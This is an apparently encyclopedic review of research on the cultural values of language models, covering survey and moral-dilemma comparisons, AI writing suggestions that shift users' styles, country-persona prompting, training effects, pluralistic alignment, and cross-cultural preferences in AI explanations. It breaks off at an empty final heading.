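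Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026. The Decoder reports that the new study covered 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May and found that Claude's values differed systematically between models and between languages. The researchers reduced thousands of value labels to four dimensions, based on which values tended to appear together, such as "warm" and "encouraging". These dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation left after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that it labelled some languages differently from others. Showing that Claude fits its users' cultures would also require evidence of what speakers of each language value.

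### Agreement and disagreement with questionnaires

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested the same values in questionnaire answers and in behaviour by putting 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet both as survey questions and as requests for advice. It compared the responses with data from 90 nations and found that Claude's values were closest to those of people in Northern European and English-speaking countries. When *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave models decisions with several culturally legitimate options, they tended to choose those associated with Nordic and Germanic countries.

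Both results agree with the Western lean found in questionnaire studies, and so does the marriage advice that models gave in the audit. Models seem most uniformly Western on family life, as in Vicario and colleagues' multilingual study.

On other subjects, behaviour is harder to predict from questionnaires. The audit's models gave fairly balanced advice about challenging a manager, which doesn't fit a simple description of them as individualist. In *CCD-Bench*, the models often justified their choices by citing performance or the future, but cited gender equality less than 3% of the time. A model can choose the option a Swede would probably prefer but justify it with reasons many Swedes wouldn't give.

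Results from moral dilemmas posed in many languages depart further from the questionnaire results. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The experiment had collected about 40 million responses, and the researchers used data from 130 countries. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and versions of Llama and Qwen.

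The scenarios measured six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old, women over men, and more lives over fewer. For each, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the first option and compared that with how often people did. They combined the six differences into a Euclidean distance, which could range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an average distance below 0.6.

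GPT-4o Mini's choices were furthest from people's, largely because it tended to make the same choice every time. For instance, it always spared humans over pets. A model that does this can get a poor score even if it agrees with the majority on all six preferences. If 75% of people spare the young and a model always does, the measured difference is 0.25. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0, so the distances combine real moral disagreement with a failure to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

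For most models, the distance between the model's choices and people's choices did not correlate significantly with how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a distance of 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues also found no strong relationship between a country's level of development and how well the model matched its people. In the questionnaire studies, by contrast, models usually matched people in rich Western countries better.

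The number of speakers is an imperfect measure of how much text a model learned from, because some widely spoken languages have relatively little text online. But English has many speakers and plenty of online text, so the result for English is still surprising. This may be because the dilemmas cover different subjects from the questionnaires. Cultures may disagree less about sparing five people instead of one than about divorce or religion, which would leave less room for a Western advantage.

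### How AI suggestions change people's writing

A model's cultural bias matters more if people adopt it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, while the others wrote without help.

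Suggested text made up 53% of the Indian participants' writing and 42% of the Americans'. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

That comparison doesn't show which group's writing moved towards the other's, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays written with AI in one country with essays written without it in the other. AI suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. Indian participants used more of the suggested text, which could explain why their writing moved further, even if GPT-4o's style was no closer to American writing than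 to Indian writing. Agarwal and colleagues argue that heavier reliance on AI is itself a cultural difference and part of the harm.

The AI suggestions changed style as well as subject matter. A simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written an email 82.9% of the time without AI, but only 60% of the time with it. The emails didn't mention favourite foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality. Grammar correction doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

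The essays show some of the lost details. One participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while another who wrote with suggestions described a time "filled with happiness and warmth". GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, but sushi appeared in three essays written with AI. However, most people ignored the first suggestion, and the share of Indian participants who chose Christmas barely changed (12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it).

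The very small p-values overstate the evidence for convergence, because the main test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them. Essays also became more similar within each country, so some of the convergence was towards generic writing rather than American writing. The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency holds only per accepted suggestion. Overall, suggestions reduced writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, with no significant difference between the reductions.

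The participants also completed a short values questionnaire after writing. The researchers used it to confirm that the Indian and American groups differed, not to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values. The experiment therefore shows an effect on what people wrote, which may or may not last once the suggestions stop.

People may rely on an AI's suggestions partly because they assume it is neutral. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that participants relied less on an AI after seeing an overview of values it supposedly held. Everyone saw the same overview, which wasn't meant to be a full account of the AI's values, so the effect didn't depend on measuring those values accurately.

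A later experiment tested whether influence runs only from Western cultures to others. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American workers, who wrote in their own languages. The study distinguished low-context communication, which states things directly, from high-context communication, which leaves more to be inferred and softens requests with apologies and deference. Each participant wrote to a supervisor three times, once without AI, once with a low-context draft available and once with a high-context draft.

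Without AI, the Japanese emails were more high-context than the American ones. AI drafts moved both groups' writing towards the style of the draft. Japanese participants changed most with low-context drafts and Americans with high-context ones, so people from either culture can take on an unfamiliar style.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts are more disruptive. These drafts do produce larger changes, but not necessarily because people find them more persuasive. Suppose a writer's usual style scores 2, and the writer always ends up halfway between that style and the draft. A draft that scores 4 will move the writer by 1 point, and a draft that scores 8 will move the writer by 3. Both drafts move the writer half the distance, but the second produces a larger change because it is further from the writer's usual style.

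The effect is probably smaller in everyday use than in the experiment, because the researchers chose the scenarios and drafts that contrasted most in style. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which generated the candidate drafts, all wrote in a substantially more high-context style when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese worker who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore usually get one closer to local habits than the blunt draft in the study.

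## Attempts to bring models closer to local values, and whether they should be

Experiments that change the prompt or the training can offer clues about why models' answers lean towards the West, which tests of finished models can't show. If naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to those of people there, the model already held some information about them. If extra training shifts the answers, that stage of training can produce a lean. Neither result proves that the original lean arose in the same way, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

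### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues ran the experiment that later work copies most often. They gave five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and compared the answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. To get default answers, they told each model that it was an average human being. To test whether prompting could bring the answers closer to a country's values, they added that this person was born and lived in that country. They averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", except for GPT-3, which OpenAI discontinued before they could try more than one.

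GPT-4o's default position on the map was 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from that of Jordan, the most distant country. All five models leaned towards self-expression values but varied more on the traditional-secular axis. The table shows the average distance between a model's position and each country's, with and without the country's name in the prompt.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries that moved closer |
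|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries helped is a poor measure of how well naming the country in the prompt works. It brought GPT-3's answers closer to local values for more countries than GPT-4o's, but it cut GPT-3's average distance from those values by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining average distance was 1.57 units, about the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

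The averages also hide large differences between countries. With GPT-4o, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o resembled Finns more closely when the prompt didn't mention Finland, so its default resemblance probably didn't come from accurate information about the country.

Some of the average improvement may not depend on knowledge of the countries. The default positions are far from the middle of the map, so a model that moved every persona towards the middle would reduce the average distance. Its results would improve for countries far from the defaults and worsen for those close to them, such as Finland. Jordan's result is too accurate for this to be the whole explanation.

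### Newer models and other wordings

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five models that anyone can download in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. They also used software to search for a better instruction than "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The software tried many rewordings on four-fifths of the countries and kept those that reduced the average distance. The researchers then tested the result on the remaining fifth. The last column gives the results for the most successful of their four search methods.

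| Model | No country named | Country named | Instruction found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model, and the search improved on that for four of the five. But the final test covered new countries with the same ten questions used during the search, so the gains may not extend to other subjects.

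*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) reports a broader test, in which four newer models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 countries, using seven languages. The researchers measured how much closer each kind of prompt brought a model's answers to those of people in the country, compared with its default answers in English. The gap between the two sets of answers is scored from 0 to 1, and a negative figure in the table means that the gap widened.

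| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if you are from Egypt | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from Egypt would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

The prediction prompt worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts that named a country worked about equally well. Still, it reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's figure is slightly higher, but it covers only the 79% of questions for which the model gave a usable answer. Telling the model where the user comes from, the condition closest to ordinary use, made little difference.

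No prompt could have closed the whole gap. The 21,008 answers work out at one per question for each model, country and prompt, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared each one with the full spread of human answers, which a single answer can't reproduce. Every prompt also ended by telling the model to choose the option that best matched "your view" if it was unsure. That is an odd instruction for a prediction and may have pulled some answers back towards the default.

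The gains were largest on religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.025 or less and Qwen3's predictions were worse than its default answers. Gains were also small for some models on questions about democracy and trust in institutions. The models' predictions seem to capture roughly how a religious society differs from a secular one, but much less of how Canada differs from Britain.

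Studies based on Hofstede's dimensions, which have the weaknesses described earlier, also report uneven gains. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports improvements of 3.7% for GPT-4.1, 16.7% for GPT-5 and 30.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These percentages are the change divided by the distance left afterwards. The usual method, dividing by the original distance, gives 3.6%, 14.3% and 23.6%. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), naming China in an English prompt improved the match with China by 29.8%, but naming the United States in a Chinese prompt improved the match with Americans by only 1.5%.

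### Asking how opinion divides

A country persona gives one answer at a time, although people within every country disagree. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, released in June 2026, tested whether models describe that disagreement better when researchers ask about it directly. Dillion and colleagues used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries. The survey's organisers published the data in August 2025, after the training cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, so neither model could have memorised the results.

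The researchers compared five methods:

- Repeated sampling: the model answered each question 500 times as a randomly chosen participant.
- Personas: Llama answered as 500 real participants from each country, given details such as their age, education and religion.
- Mean and standard deviation: the model estimated both numbers, and the researchers built a bell-shaped spread of answers from them.
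- Proportions: the model estimated the share of people who would choose each option.
- Combined: the researchers averaged the spreads from the previous two methods.

The table shows the share of answers that would have to change for the model's spread to match the human one, with all 32 countries pooled.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas | – | 0.37 |
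| Mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |

With repeated sampling, about half of GPT-4.1's answers would have to change, compared with about one in eight with proportions. Repeated sampling was also the worst method when the researchers analysed countries separately. Some of the narrowness that earlier studies found in models' answers therefore came from asking the same question repeatedly and treating the replies as a population.

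The models were less accurate about individual countries. GPT-4.1's estimates of average answers had a squared error of 0.25 for the United States and 0.84 for Japan. Llama estimated average answers best for India and South Africa, although the models were usually more accurate about Western countries. Yet when Llama answered as individual participants, India and South Africa were among the five countries with the largest errors, and Iceland had the smallest. Both results can hold because errors about individuals also grow when people within a country disagree more.

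Better estimates of public opinion don't change the advice a model gives, but they could help it identify contested questions. Dillion and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could then present several moral views instead of one.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

These prompts have some effect without altering the models, so the models must have learned a good deal about other countries that their default answers don't express. A shortage of non-Western text therefore doesn't fully explain the Western lean, which makes the later stages of training a more likely cause.

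Tao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, gave much more secular answers than GPT-3. They suggested that the feedback was culturally biased, and that extra rule-based rewards had reduced this bias in GPT-4. They present this as speculation, since the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later models.

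Comparing one model before and after its later training is a cleaner test. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that David Rozado found most chatbots gave left-leaning answers to political tests, while models without the later training were closer to neutral. This suggests that the lean comes from later training, but a model that chooses answers almost at random will also look neutral. *Whose Norms?* found that later training does not push every developer's models in the same direction.

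*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' stances changed during training. The researchers took pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on example answers, then on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. During this training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral.

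Training on example answers had a fast and sometimes large effect. In the WildChat set, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral, and training on it raised the smaller Llama model's neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. In the Alpaca set, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive, and training the same model on it raised supportive replies by 15 points and left neutral ones almost unchanged.

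Training on pairs of answers marked as better and worse generally had less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal. That seems too strong, because on climate change two of the three training methods raised supportive replies by 20 and 27 points. Their explanation for the small effects is more convincing. In the standard datasets, the better and worse answers usually differed in style but took the same position. When they wrote new pairs that took opposite positions, one common method raised support on immigration by 53 points, while another still changed almost nothing.

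These results show that later training can set a model's values, but they separate the effects of example answers and human feedback less clearly than they appear to. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback, so a model that learns from them may indirectly pick up the effects of that feedback. The study also measured positions on issues rather than closeness to any country's values, and it deliberately did not examine pretraining.

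Evidence about the training text is thinner. Nguyen and Ahmad found that AceGPT-7B, which had extra Arabic training, did not move towards Arab values, and they argue that the mix of training text is therefore a less likely cause than the survey method. But this was one small model that refused a question, so it can't support much of a conclusion. Adding Arabic text at the end of training may also have less effect than including it from the start. Wedgwood and colleagues had a similar result with Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic. Its predictions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco were 0.022 further from people's answers than the starting point, while GPT-5.4's were 0.114 closer. However, Jais is a small model, and its general ability could explain the difference.

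Czolgowski and Iyasele trained models directly on survey answers. They divided respondents from the United States, Slovakia and China into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked three models how important God was in each group's life. Qwen3-4B, built in China, did worst on Chinese people. The researchers then picked the five groups that Bielik-11B, a Polish model, matched least well and trained it on their answers to other survey questions. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples, took under 15 minutes and reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, with improvements for all five groups. But afterwards the model's worst matches were elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans.

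The content of the extra training may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe work by Yuu Jinnai in which English data reflecting Japanese moral norms improved a model more than Japanese data reflecting Western norms. These experiments show that later training can change a model's cultural lean. To find out how much the pretraining text contributes, researchers would have to pretrain two models on different text and then give both the same later training, which none of these studies did.

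### Feedback from more varied people

If human feedback reflects the tastes of the people who give it, recruiting more varied people should help. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tried this with the PRISM dataset, published in 2024. About 1,500 people, born or living in 75 countries between them, talked to 21 models, often about values, and marked which answers they preferred. Only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English.

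Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that varied raters aren't enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. Their example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers raters four secular replies, it can't learn from the religious raters' choices what they wanted.

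In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4o pick the more traditional answer to each of PRISM's questions. They did the same for secular, survival and self-expression values, and trained two Llama models on each set of choices. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers replaced those answers with sets that a single model had written after being told to "represent diverse values", the trained models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

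The judge's preferences stayed the same, so the difference must have come from the answers it was given. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard pairs rarely differ in position. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from human raters, because it used a judge with fixed preferences in their place.

Other work suggests that it matters who rates a model's responses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), men rated the same kinds of response as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing them with the majority rating. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) also warns that training on raters' collective judgement can miss what some groups prefer.

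Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to express different values. In every country, sizeable groups preferred each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. The 21 models, answering in English, were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. Chance probably accounts for some of the human variety, since each person's score on an axis rests on roughly seven choices, but it can't explain why almost all the models were on the same side.

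### Whether models should match local values

Supporters of matching models to local values argue that a Western default can misrepresent users. Tao and colleagues point out that many people have to write in English at work but would rather not express American values when they do. A model that leans towards self-expression may lead them to convey more trust in strangers, or more support for gender equality, than they intend. Over many users and years, small changes of this kind could alter a culture. On this view, a company that keeps the Western default is also making a choice about values.

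Opponents doubt that a country's average is the right target. It can underrepresent minorities, whom advice that follows local opinion may harm most. For example, a model used in a country where most people condemn homosexuality also serves gay men there. Zhang and colleagues' survey supports this objection, because a model tuned to the average Indian or American would suit large parts of either population badly.

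Matching models to local values can also conflict with equal rights. Eren and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues that compared models' output with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters. Models that resembled WEIRD populations less gave more culturally varied answers, but were more likely to produce output that conflicted with human rights. Supporters of matching can accept rights as a limit and reply that most differences fall well within it. Differences over how to comfort a grieving person or how much an adult owes to ageing parents, for example, rarely put anyone's rights at risk.

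Another objection is that describing a value isn't the same as endorsing it. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that a closer match with survey answers doesn't make a model morally correct, and they take no position on whether telling a model "I am from Egypt" should change its answer. For example, a model can accurately report that most people in a country oppose divorce without advising an unhappy wife there to stay.

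Some of the disagreement comes from treating different aims as one. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could accommodate many values:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable answers in a single reply.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular perspective when asked to.
- Distributional pluralism: over many replies, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

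Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does, suits simulated surveys but would be a strange way to give advice. If 80% of a population would tell a daughter to obey her parents about marriage, a model matching that population would randomly give one daughter in five the opposite advice.

Steerable pluralism, the aim behind naming a country in the prompt, partly answers the objection about minorities, because users can ask for a perspective other than their country's. It depends on the model portraying that perspective accurately, which GPT-4o failed to do for Finland. When a model drafts an email, the relevant perspective is the writer's own, which nationality only weakly indicates.

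Overton pluralism suits advice better, since the woman with the unhappy marriage could see advice based on her family's tradition alongside advice based on other views. Someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable. A developer who includes every popular answer will sometimes present a rights violation as reasonable, but allowing only answers compatible with equal rights will exclude some that are popular in certain countries.

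## Do people in different cultures want different explanations?

Most explanations that AI systems give their users are what Peters and Carman call internalist, meaning that they refer to something inside the system. Externalist explanations refer to something outside the system or person, such as a social role, a rule or the situation. Asked why a nurse is helping a patient, one person might give the internalist explanation that she wants to relieve his pain, and another the externalist explanation that looking after patients is her job.

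Peters and Carman argue that internalist explanations may suit some cultures better than others. Their argument has three premises:

1. Explainable AI (XAI) for ordinary users mostly gives internalist explanations.
2. People in individualist cultures tend to explain behaviour by what is inside a person, while people in collectivist cultures more often explain it by roles, norms and circumstances.
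3. People want the same kind of explanation for a machine's output as for a person's behaviour.

The first premise is well supported, since hardly any of the user studies that Peters and Carman reviewed had considered externalist explanations. The other two are more doubtful. The third is largely implicit in their paper and comes from XAI researchers who defend internalist explanations on the grounds that people expect them. Peters and Carman conclude only that many people in collectivist cultures may prefer externalist explanations, and they knew of no study that had tested this. They also accept that experts who debug a system need to know what is happening inside it.

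AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, says that people who get an unsatisfactory explanation are likely to distrust a system even if its decisions, such as medical diagnoses, are accurate.

### The paired explanations

To show what an externalist explanation from an AI system might look like, Peters and Carman rewrote four explanations from published studies. One was the message from the learning program Wiski:

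- Internalist: "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!"
- Externalist: "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

The two versions differ in several ways. The second drops the word "thinks", mentions other students and gives a kind of evidence. If students in India preferred it, that might be because they like comparisons with their peers, dislike software that claims to think, or find the second reason more convincing. Both versions also mention the student's level, which is a fact about the student rather than the program.

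The other pairs have similar problems. In one, the internalist version gives the system's confidence in its answer, while the externalist version instead says that the system's task is to find the most likely result. People from any culture might want the confidence figure when deciding whether to rely on the answer. In another pair, both versions cite the same decision factors, and the main difference is that the internalist version says a program called ShapeBot "knows" the answer, while the externalist version says its task is to give the answer. A fair experiment would need versions of similar length that contain equally useful information.

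The distinction is also hard to apply to some common explanations. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a low income and existing debts counted against the application. This explanation is internalist by Peters and Carman's definition, because it reports the factors the bank's model used. But it also attributes the refusal to the applicant's circumstances, so it might satisfy someone who prefers situational explanations.

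Words such as "thinks" could be a problem for a different reason. Peters and Carman cite research suggesting that some non-Western languages and cultures have no close equivalents of the Western concepts of thinking, belief and desire. In some Pacific societies, social norms discourage people from speculating in public about what others are thinking. If the problem is the wording, developers could remove the verb without changing the kind of reason they give.

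### Experiments on how people explain behaviour

The best-known evidence for the second premise is Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of people in Chicago and Mysore, a city in southern India. According to Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, participants described misconduct they had witnessed and explained why the person had done it. One Indian participant had paid a worker in advance for work the worker never did, and blamed the worker's precarious finances. One American, whose colleague had taken credit for their ideas, blamed the colleague's selfishness. The table shows what share of explanations referred to the wrongdoer's personality and what share referred to the context.

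| Participants | Personality | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 45% | 15% |
| Indians | 15% | 32% |

Americans mentioned personality three times as often as Indians did, and Indians mentioned context about twice as often as Americans did. The remaining 40% of American explanations and 53% of Indian ones must have been of other kinds. In Mysore, context was more common than personality but still accounted for only a third of explanations.

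Older American children also referred to personality more often, in 30% of their explanations at age 15 compared with 13% at ages 8 to 11. This suggests that people learn the habit as they grow up, as a cultural account would predict.

In *Culture and Cause* (1994), Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared Americans and Chinese people in three studies. In the first, American and Chinese students differed in the causes they saw for social events, but not for physical events. In the second, English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminals' dispositions, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by the criminals' situations. In the third, Chinese survey respondents weighted personal and situational causes differently from Americans. The newspaper study is useful because it examined explanations written for ordinary readers, although journalists' habits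 may differ from those of the public.

In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett tested a more specific tendency called correspondence bias, in which people infer others' attitudes or character from their behaviour even when the situation is enough to explain it. According to Carleton College's *Choi & Nisbett (1998)*, a teaching summary, 202 students at the University of Michigan and 159 at a university in Seoul read a short essay for or against capital punishment. The researchers told some students that the writer had chosen the side, and others that someone had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour).

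The last column of the next table shows the difference between the average attitude that students attributed to writers of essays in favour and to writers of essays against. An assigned essay is weak evidence of the writer's real opinion, so the difference would be close to zero if students fully allowed for the assignment.

| Participants | Writer chose the side | Someone assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
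| Americans | 38.8 | 37.0 |
| Koreans | 42.2 | 29.2 |

Learning that the writer had no choice reduced the difference by 5% among the Americans and 31% among the Koreans. The Koreans therefore took more account of the situation, but they still made the same mistake to a large degree. When the writer had a choice, the Koreans drew slightly stronger conclusions about attitudes than the Americans. The samples differed in gender as well as nationality, with women making up half the Americans but only 13% of the Koreans.

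*Causal Attribution Across Cultures*, a review by Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999), concludes that explaining behaviour by people's dispositions is widespread in all cultures. East Asians differ mainly in putting more weight on context and in seeing dispositions as more changeable. They avoid correspondence bias better than Westerners do, as long as the situational constraints are obvious.

This supports a weaker version of the second premise than the one Peters and Carman use. They write that participants from collectivist cultures preferred external explanations to internal ones. If East Asians use both kinds, developers would do better to add information about the context than to replace the internal explanation. In another study that Peters and Carman cite, Korean participants wanted more contextual information than Americans did when explaining behaviour, which fits this reading.

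Cultures may also differ in how much detail people want. Peters and Carman report a 2014 study by Gary Klein and colleagues in which Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations for situations with no definite cause, while American participants preferred simpler ones. Mueller and colleagues (2019) mention in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that the same research also found that people tend to prefer a complex explanation to a simple one when they can compare the two. A study that shows each person one explanation could therefore get a different result from a study that lets people choose, even in the same country. The amount of detail is also separate from the internalist-externalist distinction, because a long explanation can be entirely about the inside of a model.

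### Evidence against a simple divide

Early researchers sometimes treated the differences as nearly absolute. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a paper written for a report on ageing research, presents results from India, China and Japan as anomalies for American theories of social psychology. Later experiments made the contrast look smaller. Douglas Krull and colleagues reported in 1999 that East Asian participants also showed correspondence bias in the same kind of essay task that Choi and Nisbett used.

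Morris and Peng's results were also hard to repeat. When researchers in Taiwan balanced the nationalities of the people in the stories and used students who had stayed in their home country, they found no general Chinese preference for situational explanations. They argued that an unusual sample and poorly matched stories could explain the original result. They also found that after Taiwan's 2000 presidential election, voters who had opposed a losing candidate attributed his defeat to his personal qualities more than his supporters did. People from the same culture can therefore favour either kind of explanation, depending on whose behaviour they are explaining.

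Outside East Asia, results can go the other way. When 251 students in Malawi and 331 in Australia explained poverty in the Third World, the Malawians blamed the poor more and circumstances less than the Australians did. A theory that links collectivism to situational explanations would predict the opposite, although the students in Malawi may have been thinking of people they knew, and the Australians of distant strangers.

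The labels "individualist" and "collectivist" are also open to question. Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka reviewed comparisons of Japan and the United States and concluded that most did not support the common view that Japanese people are more collectivist than Americans. If they are right, any real difference between Japanese and American explanations would need another cause. Peters and Carman themselves suggest that researchers could study users' cultural backgrounds without these categories.

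There is also a gap between what the psychologists measured and what AI systems say. Lillard (1997), in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, lists several ways to explain why a woman is jiggling her leg:

- Trait: she is a nervous person.
- Belief and desire: she wants to lose weight and thinks that jiggling will help.
- Situation: she is about to give a speech.
- Biology: she has just drunk three cups of coffee.

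Lillard points out that most research compared explanations by traits with explanations by situations, so little was known about how often people in different cultures used other kinds of explanation. Miller counted references to personality, and Choi and Nisbett measured inferences about attitudes. "Wiski thinks your current level matches" is closer to an explanation by belief. People in Mysore might rarely call a wrongdoer selfish but still readily explain people's actions by their beliefs.

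Ethnography gives some support to the idea that people in different cultures want different explanations. Lillard describes the Ilongot, a Philippine group of about 3,500 people, as taking little interest in what was inside a person and focusing on social relations. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo studied them in the 1960s and 1970s. Many other ethnographies contain similar claims, but accounts of small societies from decades ago are weak evidence about what explanations users of a banking app in Manila want today.

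### From explaining people to explaining machines

Even large cultural differences in how people explain each other's behavior might not extend to software. Morris and Peng found that Americans and Chinese people differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones. A user who sees a loan classifier as a calculating device, rather than as something like a person, may therefore want the same explanation in either country.

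People probably treat a chatbot that writes "I think" more like an agent than they treat a coloured overlay on an X-ray. This tendency may also vary by culture. Peters and Carman cite research by Jessica Van Brummelen and colleagues in which participants from non-WEIRD countries emphasised the artificial qualities of virtual agents, while those from WEIRD countries emphasised their human-like qualities. If this holds more widely, people in collectivist cultures would be less likely to explain AI systems the way they explain people, and the cultural difference would matter least for the users Peters and Carman are most concerned about.

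Rejecting the third premise would also weaken the usual case for internalist XAI. Some researchers recommend explanations that resemble talk of beliefs and desires because people explain one another's behavior that way. If people don't think of a classifier as an agent, that reason doesn't apply to American users either. Developers could still defend internalist explanations as useful, since a list of factors, for instance, can show an applicant what to change before applying again.

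The user's task and level of expertise could matter more than culture. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) had people make simulated loan decisions with two AI systems, 15 with each. Novices' trust depended most on whether they received an explanation, while experts' trust was better matched to the systems. Liebherr and colleagues (2025) found that people's need for explanation depended crucially on how much they had personally invested.

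People's expectations also affect which explanations they want. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an experiment on factual explanations, which give the reasons for a result, and counterfactual ones, which show what would have changed it. Factual explanations seemed appropriate when the AI gave the answer people expected, but neither kind did when it gave a different one. A person's need for an explanation can therefore change between decisions even though their culture hasn't.

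### Direct tests across countries

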